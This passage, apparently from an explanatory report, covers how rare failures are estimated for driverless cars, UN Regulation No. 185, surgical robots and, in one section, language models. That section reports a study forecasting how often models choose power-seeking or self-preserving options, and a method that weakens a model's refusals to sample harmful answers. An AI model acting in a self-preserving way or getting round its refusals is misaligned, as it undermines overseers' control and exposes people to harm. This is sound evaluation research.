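The Michigan group has since built the method into an assessment that outsiders could run without access to a car's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Driver Licensing Test of basic skills and a Driving Intelligence Test that estimates a crash rate over whole trips. The group's two-part revision, published in October 2026, renames the first test the Behavioral Competency Test.

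The crash-rate test needs simulated people who make mistakes, because drivers in standard traffic models never crash. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give every simulated driver a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. They adjusted these probabilities until the mix of simulated crashes resembled the real one. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match is reassuring but partly expected, because the group used Michigan crash data to set the error rates.

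The group then tested Autoware (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). It showed 6 of the 14 basic skills, and a single collision in any run meant failing that skill. It hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases. In the Driving Intelligence Test, the group estimated from about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

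This result shows that the assessment can expose a poor driving system, but it hardly tests whether the method can measure the crash rate of a good one. At Autoware's rate of one crash per 330 miles, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The examiners gave Autoware the exact position of every object, bypassing its cameras and other sensors, so the test could not have revealed a fault like the one that made the Uber car keep reclassifying a pedestrian.

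The method may also miss mistakes that only software makes. To decide which vehicle to make dangerous, Liu and colleagues estimate how likely a human driver would be to crash in the tested car's place. If software fails where a person would cope easily, its crashes may occur in traffic that the simulator has not made more dangerous. Those crashes would then have weights close to 1, as in the second red-light example.

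The skills test is sensitive to its details, so a pass on a skill is weaker evidence than it seems. Autoware passed six skills in both the 2025 and 2026 versions, but not the same six. In 2025 it failed when another car cut in and passed when turning left across traffic. In 2026 these two results were reversed, and two others also changed. The group had changed the test cases for several skills, which may explain some of the difference.

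The full laps also revealed faults that nobody had specified in advance. In one, a car edging into a small roundabout caused Autoware to replan its path and then get stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the group reported it.

A Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 did better on the real track, passing all ten tests. A robotic platform carried a dummy car into the Tesla's path in five tests and a dummy child in the other five. Even if these had been a random sample of such encounters, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Liu and colleagues present the trial only to demonstrate that the procedure works on a commercial car.

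### Searching for failures

A developer looking for faults to fix may not need a crash rate. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a system to fail, using a learning program that varies what happens around the system. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A variant finds failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would suit a developer comparing a software update with the previous version. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars.

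Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search tends to produce crashes that no driver could have avoided and to rediscover the same few types. They found a wider range of crashes when they built knowledge of driving into the search. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, started from reconstructed Chinese road crashes and tested Baidu's Apollo software on variations of them. The search covered 97% of the scenarios in which the software crashed, but only within the situations in the crash records.

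If a simulation finds 40 crashes in 1,000 searches, all 40 may be versions of one freak event, so the count does not show that the car is dangerous. Tests that simply make traffic more aggressive do not show this either. In *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a platform that mixes real and virtual vehicles, aggressive traffic raised the frequency of hazardous events from 2.64% to 5.80%. The test became harder, but without weights for how likely such traffic is in reality, the increase cannot be used to estimate how often the car would meet such events on the road.

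*Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (Farid, Schleede and colleagues, 2024), from the robotaxi company Zoox, describes a method that groups similar recorded driving scenes and predicts which scenes are likely to end in a collision when simulated. The method runs the difficult scenes more often, then weights the results by how common each kind of scene is. Using real scenes removes some doubts about the traffic model, but the method cannot test a situation that Zoox's cars have never recorded.

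### From near misses to crashes

Testers can use near misses to estimate a crash rate from real traffic before anyone has crashed. Researchers often define near misses by time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Another measure is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. Both measures reach zero in a crash.

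Extreme value theory estimates the probability of a crash by extrapolating from the closest encounters in traffic. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023), a review, describes two ways to select these encounters. Analysts can take the closest one in each block of time, such as an hour, or every one closer than some threshold. They then fit a curve to the measurements of closeness and use it to estimate the probability of reaching zero, which means a crash.

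Suppose a camera at a junction records 1,000 encounters a month with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and the number halves each time that threshold is lowered by 0.15 seconds. A crash is a time to collision of zero, which is ten halvings away, so the forecast is about one crash a month. If the number halved every 0.1 seconds, there would be fifteen halvings and the forecast would be one crash in 33 months. A modest error in estimating how quickly the number falls can thus change the forecast more than thirtyfold.

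The theory has done fairly well in ordinary traffic. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites studies in which it predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models, even though it needs no crash records. Outperforming those models does not establish that its predictions are accurate. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) also points out that the theory assumes the process behind the encounters is smooth enough to extend to levels nobody has observed.

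The assumption that near misses predict crashes may not hold for driving software. A person who tends to brake late will have many near misses. But software with a fault like the Cruise car's misjudgement of an articulated bus can go from keeping a comfortable margin to crashing, with few near misses in between. Near misses are therefore a better proxy for crashes caused by poor timing than for those caused by failing to recognise something.

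### Rare answers from language models

Developers of language models face the same problem of scale. They may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to predict behaviour at the larger scale from the smaller test. A model that refuses a harmful request nearly every time still has some small probability of answering it. This probability serves the same purpose as time to collision, because it measures how close a query came to causing harm even when the model refused.

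Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small values. For the riskiest queries, the theory predicts a nearly straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. They can then use a test of 1,000 queries to forecast the score of the riskiest query among 100,000.

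They tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler curve fitted to all the queries did so 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model, but a test that only records no harmful answers gives no forecast.

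Most of these experiments used a further proxy, the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. The forecasts remained accurate when Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from a smaller model. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options under different developer instructions. Their average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler curve. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently with real tools.

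The forecasts also assume that later queries will come from the same source as the test queries, although attackers change their methods and ordinary users find new uses for a model. OpenAI's replay of past conversations makes the test queries more realistic, but old conversations cannot include uses that people find later.

Estimating a very small p for even one query takes many samples, but importance sampling can reduce the number needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing that a single answer can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

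To need fewer attempts, they altered a model's internal activity to make it less inclined to refuse, then sampled answers from this unsafe version. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. The condition from the traffic example applies here too, so the unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could. Mixing some of the original model into the unsafe one guarantees this. The method matched plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answers.

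Small changes in wording could greatly change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% in the worst rewording. The lower figure is uncertain, because the 10,000 plain samples used as a check cannot confirm a probability that small. Still, the gap is so large that a low risk for one phrasing is poor evidence about the risk for another.

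Their estimates from some of the rephrased requests also predicted the worst risk among the rest. This was easier than the forecast Jones and colleagues attempted, because the unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set and a random split can put rewordings of the same request in both.

The method requires access to a model's internal workings and a reliable judge of which answers are harmful. So far Angell and colleagues have applied it only to single answers from small models that do not reason at length before answering. For longer exchanges, they propose adding a simulated user who responds to each answer. The estimate would then depend on how realistically that user behaves, just as the Michigan crash rates depend on the simulated drivers.

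## The UN rules of 2026 for approving driverless cars

The European Union, Britain, Japan and others require an authority to approve a new type of car before its maker can sell it. With a driverless car, the authority must decide before the car has driven far in public, so it relies on the maker's simulations, track tests and early road trials. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules on what this evidence must contain. They cover cars that do all the driving within a stated operational design domain, even if a person sometimes has to take over. Driver-assistance systems, which need constant supervision, fall under other rules.

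### Who has to apply them

The forum voted twice because its members belong to two overlapping treaties. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote and unanimously backed UN Regulation No. 185. A car approved in one country under this agreement can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China have not joined it. They were among 13 countries that adopted the same requirements, as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement that does not oblige them to recognise each other's approvals.

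The global technical regulation is a template for national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country should start a process to adopt some or all of the regulation, but can decline by giving written reasons. China is preparing a national regulation that follows the template and adds more detailed provisions.

Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, but not before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the treaty's parties on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. A country can still exempt itself by objecting or by giving notice that it will not apply the regulation.

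### The evidence a maker must supply

Makers must show that their organisation can manage safety through a safety management system, which sets out how they identify hazards, control suppliers, test the car and respond to faults throughout its life. Auditors inspect this system. Because good procedures don't guarantee that the car will drive safely, the maker must also submit a safety case, which Waymo writes although no federal law requires it. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's commentary on the draft, explains that the maker must describe the operational design domain and argue from evidence that no unreasonable risk remains.

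The test evidence comes from simulation, tracks and real roads. The maker chooses a measure of how much of the domain its tests cover, sets a target and justifies both. The authority then assesses whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" is enough to support the safety case, according to the clause quoted in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* by Foretellix, a company that sells testing software. A maker can therefore use simulation for collisions that nobody should stage, a track for braking on a wet surface, and public roads for ordinary traffic. But coverage is measured only against the maker's list of conditions. If that list left out police hand signals, the maker could report full coverage and still miss one of the faults for which Waymo recalled its cars in November.

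The authority can also run confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal that would let the assessor choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. Testing outside it could show, for example, whether a car limited to clear weather stops safely when fog comes down. The tests may be virtual if the simulator is suited to them. They can show that a maker's results are unreliable, but there are too few of them to measure a crash rate.

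### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Simulation can supply far more scenarios than a track, so the simulator's accuracy matters a great deal. The rules require the maker to show that the simulator is accurate enough for each stated use. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, from a simulator company, lists what makers had to document under the draft: the tools' scope, limitations and assumptions, the sources of uncertainty, and estimates of numerical error, which arises because a computer calculates motion in small steps. Makers must also explain any differences between simulated and real results.

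An invented example shows what this involves. A car is travelling at 30 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead and stops in the lane. If v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 30 km/h, v is 8.3 metres per second. The simulator assumes a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, so the car travels 2.5 metres before braking and 5.0 metres while braking, and stops half a metre short of the pedestrian.

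Engineers repeat the case on a track, with a real van and a dummy on a motorised platform. They measure when the software first detects the dummy, how long it takes to start braking, how hard it brakes and where the car stops, and compare each figure with the simulator's. Suppose the real delay is 0.5 seconds, because the camera takes longer than expected to recognise a person half hidden behind a van. The car now needs 9.1 metres to stop and hits the dummy at about 14 km/h. If the engineers had placed the dummy 12 metres away and recorded only whether the car hit it, they would have missed the longer delay, because the car would have stopped in time both in the simulator and on the track.

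Once the engineers have corrected the delay, they need to check the simulator against track runs that they did not use for the correction. They also have to account for uncertainty in the delay. If it varies between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds from run to run, the stopping distance varies between 8.3 and 10.0 metres. A cautious maker would simulate the whole range and count a scenario as passed only if the car stops in time with the longest delay. With the pedestrian 9.5 metres away, the car would usually stop in time but would still fail the scenario.

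The corrected simulator can then vary the pedestrian's pace, the height of the van, the light and the road surface in thousands of combinations. Its results become less reliable the further these conditions are from those tested on the track. A dozen runs on a dry track at 30 km/h are poor evidence that the simulator is accurate for a wet road at 50 km/h. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that earlier UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual with physical tests and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared. It cautions that passing such a check supports only a limited conclusion and does not show that the car's perception is robust.

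Engineers cannot ask people to step out in front of the car on public roads, but the car will pass thousands of parked vans, so the engineers can record whether it slows down when its view is blocked, how often it brakes for no reason, and how close pedestrians are to traffic when they appear. If pedestrians appear closer than the simulated scenarios allowed, the maker has to add new scenarios. Slowing down matters because at 20 km/h, a car with the same half-second delay stops in 5 metres.

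### Who checks the simulator

Under Regulation No. 185, a national approval authority reviews the safety case. Under the template, a country may designate an assessor to do this instead, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Either reviewer needs staff who understand simulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, told NHTSA that no jurisdiction could yet assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisaged. The Alliance has an interest in lighter review, but assessors do have little practice. The European Union has required a credibility assessment since 2022. From October that year, the Dutch vehicle authority, a European Commission research centre and Siemens worked through the procedure for a single use, automated valet parking, to learn how to apply it.

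A simulator also combines many models, such as those of cameras, tyres, weather and pedestrians. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five credibility frameworks, including the EU's, and finds that all five were designed to assess single models, which leaves open how to judge an assembled simulator. In the van example, the camera model and the brake model could both be accurate while the delay between them was wrong. The paper also describes the EU regulation as general and qualitative, and calls for less reliance on makers' declarations and more evidence that others can verify.

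The UN group is still working on these questions. In October 2026 the European Commission listed credibility and testing issues for a second phase of work, and Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan raised the problem of cars in which one AI model handles the whole task, from camera images to driving decisions. Their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. They also need a more realistic simulator. The Michigan examiners could give Autoware the exact position of every object, but a model that drives directly from images needs simulated images that affect it as real ones would.

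### Duties after approval

Makers must monitor their cars in service, report serious events to the authorities and equip each car to record safety data. The Alliance objected that the draft's injury threshold, "medical attention", could include someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. But a threshold that is too high would be worse for learning about faults than one that is too low. If only injuries or damage had to be reported, the reports would have missed the illegal school-bus passes behind Waymo's 2025 recall, because none of them led to a collision.

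Regulators are therefore also considering near misses. A European Commission presentation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reported how well two measures distinguished crashes from normal driving, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. Both measures are good at recognising a crash, but these results do not show that a fleet with fewer near misses will later have fewer crashes.

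### The dispute over the standard

The rules require a driverless car to pose no unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, but they set no numerical threshold for either standard. The Alliance argues that nobody can yet measure the human benchmark, and quotes NHTSA's statement that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist". Until research provides them, it would rely on "unreasonable risk", though that is no easier to measure. The Alliance also wants a clear threshold for sufficient testing, which is in tension with its request for fewer detailed rules on simulation, such as the requirement to document the qualifications of individual staff.

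Whether the software passes in the van example depends on the benchmark. Britain has proposed that makers explain how they apply the benchmark, and accepts either a reference driver or a description of good behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). One possible reference driver passes the van at 30 km/h and takes a second to brake. That driver travels 8.3 metres before the brakes act and hits a pedestrian 8 metres ahead at full speed, so software that hits her at 14 km/h does better. But a careful driver slows down when a van blocks the view, and the same software fails by that standard. Because countries applying Regulation No. 185 must accept each other's approvals, a lenient reading in one country could allow the car onto roads in all the others.

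Some critics think the rules set a low standard. Holzer, in *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, calls the requirements for driving skill manageable. A fleet could also match a careful human driver on average even if all its cars share a dangerous fault. For example, seven Waymo cars drove into the same kind of road closure on one day.

The drafters deliberately made the rules flexible. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Khastgir, whose research group contributed to the rules, describes the safety case and continuous learning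 from deployment as a departure from traditional vehicle regulation.

Makers can design cars to pass fixed tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they were on a test bench. A maker that knew the official test involved a pedestrian 8 metres away from a car travelling at 30 km/h could tune its software for that case and neglect others. A fixed list would also go out of date as driving systems change. These are good reasons not to rely on fixed tests alone, but regulators could still require minimum scores on scenarios that the assessor draws at random and keeps secret. Such a minimum would make approvals in different countries easier to compare.

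The motoring federation FIA supports the rules but regards them as a beginning. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), it expects the true test to come from operational experience, which makes approval one more stage of gradual exposure.

### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which by law must be objective and measurable. A safety case does not fit easily into such a standard, and the Alliance argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical infrastructure to review one before a car goes on sale. The Alliance would prefer the agency to audit carmakers' documents and focus on enforcement after deployment. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not write the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance,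 which may include chapters on safety cases, validation and work zones, and will take comments until at least July 2027.

Some US states require permits for driverless cars, but the federal regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts once a fault has appeared. It received Waymo's recall report on construction zones after Waymo's cars had driven into closed ones 13 times. Under Regulation No. 185, an authority could ask a maker how its simulated construction zones compared with real ones before approving the car for freeways.

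## Surgical robots: from simulator to cadaver, live animal and patient

Developers of surgical robots can test on closer stand-ins for the human body than a dummy on a motorised platform. They start with simulated organs, then move to dead tissue, living animals under anaesthesia, and finally patients.

Most surgical robots in hospitals are remote-controlled tools. The surgeon sits at a console, and the machine copies their hand movements through small cuts in the patient. Researchers are now training programs to make some of those movements themselves. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits. A surgeon placed the instruments, told the program which phase of the operation it was in, and could take back control at any moment. The team, from Seoul National University Hospital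 and the company Rosota, reported results from every stage of testing, so readers can check how well each stage predicted the next.

### Learning from hand-held instruments

The program learned by imitating a surgeon. Yee and colleagues fixed a small sensor unit to the shaft of the surgeon's ordinary instruments. It recorded each instrument's depth, rotation, tilt and jaw opening while a camera filmed the scene. A neural network learned from these recordings to predict the surgeon's movements over the next 1.6 seconds. Two robot arms carry out the first part of the predicted movements, and the network then predicts again from a new camera image.

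The first recordings came from dead rabbits. Two surgeons worked on two specimens inside a training box and recorded 533 attempts, totalling 74 minutes. They rehearsed the cut without making it, and divided the tissue only once, at the end.

### Comparing 31 designs in simulation

The team built a simulator from depth-camera recordings of the cadavers, with six organs that deform when an instrument presses on them. They gave the organs a softness typical of such tissue rather than fitting it to the specimens. They then tested 31 designs of the program in closed loop, with 16 runs of 15 seconds each.

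Their main safety measure was how far an instrument's shaft drifted from its pivot point at the trocar, the narrow tube through which the instrument enters the abdomen. The instrument has to pivot there because a shaft that moves sideways pulls on the abdominal wall. In the simulator, the shaft drifted when the program pushed hard on tissue or drove an instrument into the floor. A drift of more than 10 mm counted as a violation and ended the run. Drift is a narrow proxy for injury, since an arm can pivot perfectly and still cut the wrong organ.

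A robot can also have a low violation rate without doing the task. GR00T-H, a large robot model for medical use, violated the limit in only 12% of runs but never closed its jaws on tissue. Yee and colleagues therefore ranked the designs by how often they lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and gripped the tissue without a violation. The best design completed all three steps without a violation in 81% of runs and violated the limit in the other 19%.

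A cheaper way to choose would have been to hold back some recordings and measure how closely each design predicted the surgeon's movements. That would have favoured the wrong designs. Part of the network is an image-recognition model that had already learned from other pictures, and the team varied how many of its layers they retrained on surgery:

| Layers retrained | Error on recorded data | Simulated runs with a violation | Simulated runs that gripped the tissue at the site without a violation |
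|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 (chosen) | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

As the error fell, violations rose from 6% to 69%. A test on recordings is open-loop, so the program never has to recover from its own small mistakes.

The recordings also contained a timing fault. In the first version of the sensor unit, depth readings arrived about a third of a second later than rotation and tilt. A program trained on the uncorrected data had a lower error than one trained on the corrected data (0.138 against 0.148), but it managed a violation-free lift in only 19% of simulated runs, compared with 81%. One likely reason for the lower error is that the held-back recordings had the same fault, so the program matched them better by reproducing it.

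Each design was run only 16 times, so the chosen design's 19% represents three runs, with a 95% interval of 7% to 43%. Its score was also the best of 31 noisy ones, so it was probably partly due to luck. Only the chosen design was tried on the real robot, so nobody knows whether the designs that did badly in the simulator would have been dangerous in reality.

### The cadaver rig

On two real robot arms with a rabbit cadaver, the chosen design ran for about 18 minutes over 15 sessions without a violation. If it violated the limit in 19% of real sessions, the chance of 15 sessions without a violation would be only 4%. The small drift is stronger evidence that the simulator overstated the risk. Drift never exceeded 0.23 mm on this rig, about a fortieth of the simulator's limit, and it stayed below 1 mm in the live animals. The softness of the simulated organs may partly explain the difference.

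A false alarm is safer than a missed danger, but it can still mislead. A team that looked only for the fewest simulated violations would have chosen the version with no retrained layers, which barely gripped the tissue.

The rig tests also confirmed a problem seen in the simulator. The program's input covers only the last 0.2 seconds, too little to determine whether it should be reaching for the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument or cutting. A second network was meant to identify the phase from the video. In the simulator, using this network's predictions instead of the correct phase had reduced successful runs from 81% to 25%. On the rig, the predictor typically jumped to the final phase within 11 seconds and stayed there. The rig's clean safety record is therefore less reassuring, since the program may have spent much of the time working in the wrong phase.

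In the live animals, the team had the surgeon choose the phase by pressing a key. This was a good decision, because the phase predictor matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of the live control steps, and random guessing among the four phases would have matched on 25%. Since the surgeon chose the phases, the rabbit result reflects the performance of the program and the surgeon together.

### Live rabbits

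Yee and colleagues then retrained the chosen design from scratch on 849 recordings from four live rabbits. In these operations the surgeon cut tissue with an electric current (electrosurgery), so the program also had to learn when to switch the current on.

To find out whether the cadaver recordings still helped, they trained other versions that started from the cadaver program. With a quarter of the live data, this reduced the error on held-back recordings from 1.413 to 1.221. With half of the data it made no difference, and with all of it the error fell by about 1%. Cadaver data therefore added little once there was enough live data. They conclude that a program for live tissue must learn from live tissue, but the evidence for that is weaker, because it relies partly on the kind of error that had just proved misleading, and nobody tried the cadaver-trained program in a live animal.

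Before operating, the team tested the program on recordings not used to train it, with error limits fixed in advance. It wrongly called for current at a rate of 1.9%, against a limit of 5%, and failed to call for it when needed at a rate of 3.2%, against a limit of 30%. The higher limit for missed calls makes sense because a wrong call burns tissue, while a missed one leaves it uncut.

During the operations, current could flow only if five conditions held:

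- the program's output passed a threshold
- it asked for current twice in a row
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed
- the system was armed
- the operator's interlock allowed it

A drift of more than 5 mm at the trocar, half the simulator's limit, would abort the operation.

The program operated on four new rabbits in one day. In three, it went from reaching for the appendix to cutting through it without the surgeon touching the instruments, taking 34, 17 and 15 seconds. The largest drift was 0.84 mm. In the fourth, the left arm was in an awkward position at the handover. A monitor in the arm's controller stopped it before the program had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation with no gross abnormality.

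Yee and colleagues also report that the jaws were closed in all 108 samples taken while current flowed. This shows that the third condition worked, but it shows little about the program, because current could not have flowed with the jaws open. None of the five conditions checks what the jaws are holding. Only the surgeon could do that, with little time to react. The controller allowed the instruments to move at up to 50 mm per second, so if the surgeon took half a second to react, an instrument could have travelled 25 mm in that time.

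### Training in a simulator

The Seoul team used its simulator to compare designs, while a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) trained its program in a simulator called SurRoL. According to CUHK, the program held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in live animals without further real-world training. A simulator's errors matter less for holding tissue and picking up gauze than for cutting, because a surgeon can usually let go of the tissue or pick up the gauze again.

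General-purpose robot models, which take instructions in everyday language and are meant for many tasks, have done worse in the same simulator. Sun, He and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVLA-Bench*, trained four of them on surgical tasks and gave each 50 attempts per task. The best picked up gauze in 78% of attempts when nothing else was in the scene. None picked up a needle in more than 10% of attempts, or placed gauze on a bleeding site in more than 2%. Simulation is a good filter here because models that perform this poorly don't need to be tested on animals.

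SurRoL's physics engine handles soft objects badly, so Sun and colleagues replaced physical contact with a rule that attaches an object to the gripper if the gripper is in the right place and moving in the right way. Tissue in such a simulator can't slip or tear in the jaws, so passing a test there would be weaker evidence that a robot is safe.

### Eight out of eight

In the best-known demonstration on dead tissue, a robot from Johns Hopkins University performed part of a gallbladder removal. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that it succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders with no human intervention. The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery, a procedure that Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* breaks down into 17 tasks.

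The robot runs on two networks. One watches the operation and gives short plain-language instructions, such as to move the left gripper closer, and the other turns them into movement. According to the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), the team trained the networks on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 gallbladders. In some demonstrations, a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover. During the tests, the robot made similar mistakes and corrected them, including once when it was about to clip two tubes instead of one.

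Eight successes in a row sound conclusive, but the calculation behind the rule of three shows how little they exclude. With p as the true failure rate, the highest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)^8 = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. The shortcut 3/n would give 38%, because it is inaccurate for so few trials. A robot that fails in three operations out of ten would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

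Counting tasks instead of operations does not lower the upper limit on the failure rate per operation. Eight successful operations of 17 tasks each give 136 successful tasks, which would put the failure rate per task below about 2.2%. But a gallbladder patient needs all 17 tasks to go well, and a 2.2% risk repeated 17 times compounds to 31% again.

For the rabbits, the range is wider still. With s as the true success rate, the lower end is the rate at which three or more successes in four would have a 2.5% chance:

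4s³(1 − s) + s⁴ = 0.025, so s ≈ 0.19

The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance:

1 − s⁴ = 0.025, so s ≈ 0.99

The true success rate could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 99%. If the fourth rabbit is left out because the program never acted, the result is three successes out of three, and the failure rate could still be as high as 63%. These ranges assume independent trials, but all four operations took place on one day with the same equipment.

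Surgeons need far more certainty than this. According to the *SRT-H* page, American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so a serious error in one operation per thousand would injure about 700 people a year. Showing that a robot's error rate is lower than that would take about 3,000 operations without a serious error, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve operating on 3,000 pigs.

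Dead organs also lack much of what makes surgery difficult. ZME Science points out that they do not bleed or breathe and that the camera does not fog up. The Johns Hopkins team used red dye to imitate blood, which tests whether the program can cope with a change in appearance but not whether it can stop a haemorrhage. The robot also relied on wrist cameras too bulky to fit through the ports used in keyhole surgery. Live animals bleed and breathe, but they are usually healthy, whereas a patient's appendix is removed because it is inflamed, and it may be stuck to the tissue around it.

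### The first patients

Animal tests can't establish how often rare errors happen, so some of the evidence has to come from people. In the United States, a company that wants to try a risky new device on patients needs an investigational device exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and each patient must then give informed consent after hearing what the device will do, what could go wrong and what the usual treatment offers.

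This largely answers the objection that the parents in Austin could raise against driverless cars, because the person at risk has agreed to it and may benefit. But the patient may have to agree without knowing how large the risk is. A surgeon recruiting the first patient for a robot like the one in Seoul could honestly say only that it had succeeded on three rabbits and that nobody knows how often it fails. A patient under anaesthesia also cannot withdraw when something starts to go wrong, so the supervising surgeon has to decide for them.

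Early human trials of MIRA, a small abdominal robot that a surgeon controls throughout, went in stages. UNMC's *Virtual Incision mini-robots conduct first known human surgery* (2016) describes its first known operations on people, which were bowel resections in Paraguay during a safety and feasibility trial. The FDA later granted an exemption for a study at a limited number of American hospitals, according to UNL's *Virtual Incision Receives Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) to Initiate Study*. The agency let the final group of patients enrol only after a favourable interim report on safety, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Virtual Incision gets green light from FDA to complete clinical study enrollment*.

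These trials are small even when meant to be decisive. The main trial of EndoQuest's robot for removing growths from the bowel has 50 patients at five institutions, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *US FDA Grants Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) to EndoQuest™ Robotics*. If none of the 50 had a particular complication, the true rate of that complication could still be almost 6%.

Surgical researchers have a standard sequence for gathering such evidence, introduced in 2009 and called IDEAL after its stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* argues that the fixed route for testing drugs often does not suit operations, because an operation depends on who performs it and surgeons keep changing the technique while they learn. The table combines descriptions of the stages from *A life-cycle approach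 to digital health technology assessment* and *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*, and includes the preclinical stage that researchers have added for devices.

| Stage | Purpose | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Preclinical | Test in simulators, on tissue and in animals | None |
| 1: Idea | First use in a human, to show that it can work | Fewer than ten, highly selected |
| 2a: Development | Refine the device until its performance is stable | Few, selected |
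| 2b: Exploration | Estimate how well it works and plan a fair comparison | A large and varied group |
| 3: Assessment | Compare it with the usual treatment, preferably at random | Enough for the comparison |
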